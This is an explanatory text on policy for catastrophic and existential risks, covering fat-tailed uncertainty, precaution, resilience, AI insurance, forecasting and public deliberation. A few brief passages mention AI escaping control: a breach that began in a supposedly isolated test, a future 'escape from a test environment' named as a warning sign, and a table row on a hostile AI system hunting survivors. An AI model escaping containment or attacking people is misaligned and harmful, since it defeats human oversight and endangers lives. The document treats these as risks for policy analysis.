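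Suppose future consumption follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold fall is one step. If economists know the curve's spread, the chance of each further step down shrinks faster than the value of a dollar grows, so the expected value of an extra future dollar is finite.

In practice, anyone using a bell curve has to estimate its spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the curve into another, called Student's t, which can look almost identical in the middle but has a tail that follows a power law. More data make the tail thinner, but it still follows a power law for any finite number of observations.

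The table compares the two curves using made-up numbers. Both curves give a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing at least 90 per cent of consumption.

| Fall in consumption | Value of an extra dollar | Chance, bell curve | Chance × value | Chance, power law | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1 in 3 billion | 0.000003 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.3 |
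| 99.9% | 1 million | 1 in 10^20 | almost 0 | 1 in 243,000 | 4 |
| 99.99% | 100 million | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1 in 1 million | 98 |

With the power law, each step further into the tail adds more to the expected value of an extra future dollar than the step before, so that expected value is infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything today to leave slightly more for the worst possible future.

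Weitzman didn't take it literally. Consumption can't fall below what people need to stay alive, so he added a floor and linked it to how much society values its own survival. Call that value λ (lambda), measured per person as a multiple of yearly consumption. His "dismal theorem" states that the expected value of an extra dollar grows without limit as λ rises. With η at 2, his formulas imply that the share of consumption worth paying to remove a chance q of total catastrophe is

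qλ / (1 + qλ)

For a 0.5 per cent chance, the answer is 33 per cent of consumption if λ is 100, 83 per cent if λ is 1,000 and 98 per cent if λ is 10,000. A λ of 100 is roughly the value that economists put on one person's life. The floor makes the answer finite, but it still depends on λ, and nobody knows what λ is.

### What the critics replied

Nordhaus (2009, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*) agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Nordhaus has also explained that the expected loss is infinite only if a hazard has both a fat tail and unlimited exposure. Unlimited exposure is hard to believe, because the infinity comes from futures even worse than one in which consumption has fallen tenfold ten times and all of humanity shares about $10,000 a year.

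The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out that once the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, a fat-tailed risk doesn't always justify more spending than a thin-tailed one, which can be worth more to prevent if it has many moderately bad outcomes. He and Ian Martin later showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't judge each one separately. If it gave up 83 per cent of its consumption to remove one risk and 83 per cent of the remainder to remove another, it would have 3 per cent left. Weitzman listed about half a dozen other possible catastrophes, including pandemics and "runaway computer systems".

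The formula is also open to Pascal's mugging. Only the product of q and λ matters, so a one-in-a-million chance justifies giving up the same 83 per cent if λ is 5 million. Weitzman defended it by looking at the evidence for each hazard. He thought climate change much more worrying than a large asteroid, because his rough estimate of the chance of catastrophic warming was thousands of times higher.

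Even that estimate now looks too high. Weitzman averaged 22 studies and estimated a 5 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 7°C, before adding feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost. In 2021 the UN's climate panel judged it at least 90 per cent likely that the warming would be between 2 and 5°C. More evidence made the tail look thinner, although, as the theorem shows, it can't remove the tail altogether.

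Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the technical details, and the basic ideas survive the criticism. An official can repeat a cost-benefit analysis with several worst cases and see whether the recommended policy changes. If the recommendation changes, the analysis hasn't settled the question, even if its central estimate looks precise.

### Precaution only against ruin

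In 2014 Taleb and several colleagues proposed a precautionary principle that applies only to actions that could cause ruin, meaning irreversible harm to a whole system such as the world's food supply. Under this principle, people who want to take such an action must first show that it is safe. They consider ordinary risk analysis enough for harms that stay local, including those of nuclear power on a limited scale.

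The argument for applying the precautionary principle to risks of ruin is that small chances of ruin add up when people take them repeatedly. If each round of a bet carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 rounds is only 37 per cent. Limiting the principle to ruin also answers the common objection that precaution would forbid everything. Crossing a road can kill the person who crosses it, but the danger doesn't spread to everyone else, so the principle doesn't forbid it.

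But someone still has to decide which technologies could cause ruin. Taleb and his colleagues thought genetically modified crops could, because companies spread them around the world faster than anyone can observe their effects. Weitzman, who was just as worried about fat tails, thought these crops were much less dangerous than climate change. Countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, he argued, so a plant designed to be useful to people is unlikely to outcompete wild ones. The precautionary principle can't settle this disagreement, because it applies only after people have agreed that ruin is possible.

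Doing nothing can also lead to ruin. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) compares dangerous technologies to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. A healthy, comfortable person would refuse, but someone who can't afford treatment for a serious illness might accept. Whether a technology is worth the risk therefore depends partly on how bad life would be without it.

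Baum's example is a plan to cool the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles would fall out within five to ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped this work, temperatures would rise rapidly while the world was already in crisis, and Baum thinks the combination could cause extinction. But without the particles, severe warming could at times make much of the world's land too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors.

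Suppose using a technology carries a one-off 1 per cent chance of ruin but removes another danger that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin each year. Refusing the technology for a century then carries a 9.5 per cent chance of ruin. Refusal would be safer over that period only if the yearly danger were below about 1 in 10,000.

Precaution is easiest to defend when people lose little by waiting. In 1974 astronomers at the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico sent a message towards stars 25,000 light years away. Baum treats this as a dilemma because contact with aliens might bring scientific knowledge or disaster, and nobody knows which. But a reply would take about 50,000 years, so people in 1974 would have lost little by waiting until they understood the risk better. Advanced AI is a much harder case because people disagree about both the danger and how much they would lose by waiting.

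### Preparing for damage from any cause

Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy but still think governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. They favour resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover from it. In their view, AI mostly worsens existing dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. Good disease surveillance would help against an epidemic whether or not the person who created the pathogen had used AI.

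Some of these measures are cheap enough to justify without an accurate forecast. In 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for pandemics for $1 to $2 per person a year. At $1.50 per person, the worldwide cost is $12 billion a year. If each life is valued at $6 million, as in the nuclear accident figures, a pandemic that killed 50 million people would do $300 trillion of harm. The spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 1 in 25,000.

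The case for preparing assumes that the preparations work. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both then had high death tolls from COVID-19. A policy can be justified under almost any estimate of the danger and still fail because governments overestimate how well it works.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI developers have put more effort into preventing disasters than into responding to them. Their safety policies set out when to test a model or restrict its release, but say much less about how companies and governments would act together if these precautions failed. Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them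 act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff could then spot gaps before a crisis.

Mengesha also recommends robust decision making, in which analysts test each policy against hundreds of possible futures and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them. People who disagree about the probabilities may still agree on such a policy. However, analysts can only test policies against futures they have imagined, so they can still miss a black swan. Companies may also resist, because everyone benefits from a coordinated response but the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost.

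Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, suggest exposing AI systems to rare events under controlled conditions, so that the systems improve under stress as well as withstand it. Developers could learn a lot from small failures. But the Hugging Face breach began in a test that OpenAI thought it had isolated, so this exposure can also do harm.

### Does resilience help if nobody survives?

Recovery is impossible after extinction, but resilience can stop a global catastrophe from becoming one. In 2020 Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, described three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive with a chance to rebuild. The chance of extinction from a given hazard is

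p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery. If each is 10 per cent, p is 1 in 1,000. Halving any of the three halves p, and halving all three divides it by eight.

Money should therefore go where it can cut a probability by the largest proportion. Cutting g from 90 to 80 per cent reduces the risk by only a ninth, whereas cutting e from 2 to 1 per cent halves it. Once a large asteroid has hit, little can stop the damage from becoming global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend trying to deflect asteroids and securing food supplies for afterwards. For most other hazards, they recommend spending on all three layers if the budget is large enough, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer run out.

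Whether the last layer works depends on how a disaster would reach the survivors:

| How the disaster could end humanity | Example | Would shelters on Earth help? |
|---|---|---|
| It is everywhere at once | a deadly burst of gamma rays | probably not |
| People carry it with them | an engineered virus | yes, if the occupants are isolated in time |
| It destroys the food supply | years of darkness after an asteroid strike | yes, if the food lasts |
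| Civilisation never recovers | a nuclear war followed by a later disaster | only if survivors can rebuild |
| Someone hunts down the survivors | a hostile AI system | less, because the attacker can plan for them |

The last row matters most for AI. An attacker trying to kill everyone can look for shelters and adapt to them, so e may be close to 1 however many a government builds. Resilience would still help against an AI-designed virus or a collapse of computer networks. Against a hostile system that is already more capable than its opponents, protection has to come mostly from prevention and early response.

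Even for other disasters, new shelters may add little. Beckstead has argued that isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide much of the same protection.

The three probabilities can affect one another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread of the disease but delay research on a treatment. One disaster can also weaken the defences against the next. In 1977 a bomb at another airport sent extra planes to Tenerife. The airport became too crowded to keep planes on separate routes, and two of them collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

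### What insurers can and can't price

An insurer has a financial reason to find out how dangerous a customer is. It can charge careless companies more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them until they improve. But insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it.

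Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, expects the greatest benefit from insurance against catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. A company loses sales when it injures its customers, but it may face no market penalty when it injures other people. AI developers also have other reasons to neglect safety, such as competition for market share and rivals' ability to benefit from their safety research.

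Trout recommends making insurance against catastrophes compulsory and encouraging the leading developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers would own. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others. The law would bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owned alone. Sceptics point to cases where insurers charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged companies to complete checklists instead of reducing risk.

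Insurers price risks best when they have many past claims, losses are mostly independent and no single loss could bankrupt them. Advanced AI meets none of these conditions well. New models soon make old claims a poor guide to future losses, and a fault in one widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day.

Insurers usually respond by limiting what they will pay, which makes the price easier to calculate but leaves the largest losses uncovered. In the earlier example with an alpha of 0.7, an insurer with a $1 billion limit would cover only 12 per cent of the expected harm if losses could reach $1 trillion. Its premiums would give a developer little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

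When the tail exponent alpha is below 1, sharing independent losses equally among many firms can increase each firm's typical loss, because a large pool is more likely to contain one of the giant losses. A mutual insurer would therefore be more useful for the checks its members make on one another than for spreading losses.

Existing insurance also fails to cover the largest losses in full. American nuclear operators together provide about $16 billion of cover for an accident, roughly a tenth of what Fukushima cost. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from cyber policies. Insurance could improve safety in ways that also prevent some very large disasters, but it can't pay for such disasters or show how likely they are.

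### Can training improve judgement?

Training makes people better at forecasting ordinary events. In Tetlock's tournaments, less than an hour of training improved accuracy, measured by the Brier score, by 6 to 11 per cent. Combining many people's forecasts helps more, because some of their errors cancel out. Tetlock reports that his project's combined forecasts beat a control group's by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. These gains also came from training, teamwork and giving more weight to the best forecasters.

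Training can also reduce some biases. In experiments published in 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game that gave them practice and feedback on their errors. The biases they measured included confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Playing the game reduced the measured biases by at least 32 per cent immediately and by at least 24 per cent two months or more later.

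In a 2019 study, business students worked on a case modelled on the decision to launch *Challenger*, without knowing it was connected to their training. Those who had already had the training were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed their first impression. This is encouraging because the decision resembled a real one. But the students were given the relevant data, which governments don't have for an unprecedented disaster.

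None of these studies showed better judgement of rare extremes, and testing for it would take a great many questions. If 300 independent events each had a 1 per cent chance of happening, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, there would still be a 26 per cent chance. Even 300 questions can therefore leave doubt about which estimate was right. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be tested this way, because it can happen only once.

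The method of combining estimates also matters more when probabilities are small. If nine people put a risk at 0.1 per cent and one puts it at 10 per cent, the median is 0.1 per cent and the average is about 1.1 per cent. The average is better if the tenth person knows something important, and the median if that person is confused. A single combined figure hides this choice, so officials should see the whole range of estimates.

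### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that a small group with unusual values has shaped the study of existential risk. The group's outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", combines the hope that technology will transform human beings, the aim of maximising total well-being, and the belief that effects on the distant future can matter more than effects on people now. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers judged actions mainly by their consequences, and only some of those would want to maximise total well-being.

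These values can affect the analysis itself. Under one of Bostrom's definitions, an existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition would cover both extinction in a nuclear war and a fair, sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress. Someone who accepts it has an extra reason to oppose a long halt to AI development. Cremer and Kemp also fear that belief in such enormous stakes could justify dangerous emergency powers.

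They recommend separating research on how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, bringing in a wider range of researchers, and letting the public deliberate on policy. They accept that a moral view isn't wrong just because it is unusual, but they consider it risky to rely on one such view when nobody knows which view is right.

However, the public makes serious errors about extreme risks too, and a larger group that shares a bias will not correct it.

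The objection is weaker if participants decide questions of value and leave the estimates to specialists. Ireland did something like this before its 2018 referendum on abortion, when 99 citizens heard from experts and campaigners and then voted on what the law should allow. A similar assembly could discuss how much risk AI developers may impose on others, or how much to sacrifice for future generations. Nobody has shown that such assemblies handle rare, extreme events well, and future generations can't take part. But experts have no special authority on questions of value, so a wider group should help answer them.

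### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while good evidence about its risks takes longer to arrive. Governments that act early may impose rules that prove useless or harmful, but those that wait may act too late.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a suspected danger is real, and that a rule costing $10 billion would remove it. The government will know in five years whether the danger is real, but if it is, there is a 1 per cent chance of disaster before then. Acting now wastes an average of $9 billion, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the danger is not real. Waiting costs an average of one thousandth of the damage a disaster would do. Acting now is therefore better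 if a disaster would cost more than $9 trillion. Expected-loss analysis can produce that threshold, but it cannot reliably estimate whether the damage would exceed it.

Under the precautionary principle, a government would act immediately if a disaster could be irreversible, even if the danger was very unlikely to be real. If it spent $10 billion on each of 100 suspected dangers, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, it would spend $1 trillion with about a 90 per cent chance that none was real. The spending could still be right if one real danger would end humanity, but the people paying for it would need a good reason to believe that each danger was at least possible.

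Governments can avoid much of the dilemma by building resilience, because they can improve hospitals and backup systems before they know which danger is real. Compulsory insurance could provide evidence without halting development, because insurers would inspect developers and record near misses. Forecasters could predict warning signs within the next year, such as another escape from a test environment, so that policymakers could soon check their accuracy. A citizens' assembly could consider who should bear the harm from a mistake, which would fall on developers and users if governments act too early and on victims if they act too late.

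Governments can also decide now what evidence would make them act later. Mengesha's registry would record such commitments in a standard form so that the authority running it could compare them, though the public might not see them. Companies that broke their commitments could lose a deposit. Voluntary promises are weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). A legal trigger would be harder to abandon, but regulators would need enough access to developers' systems to know when one had crossed it.
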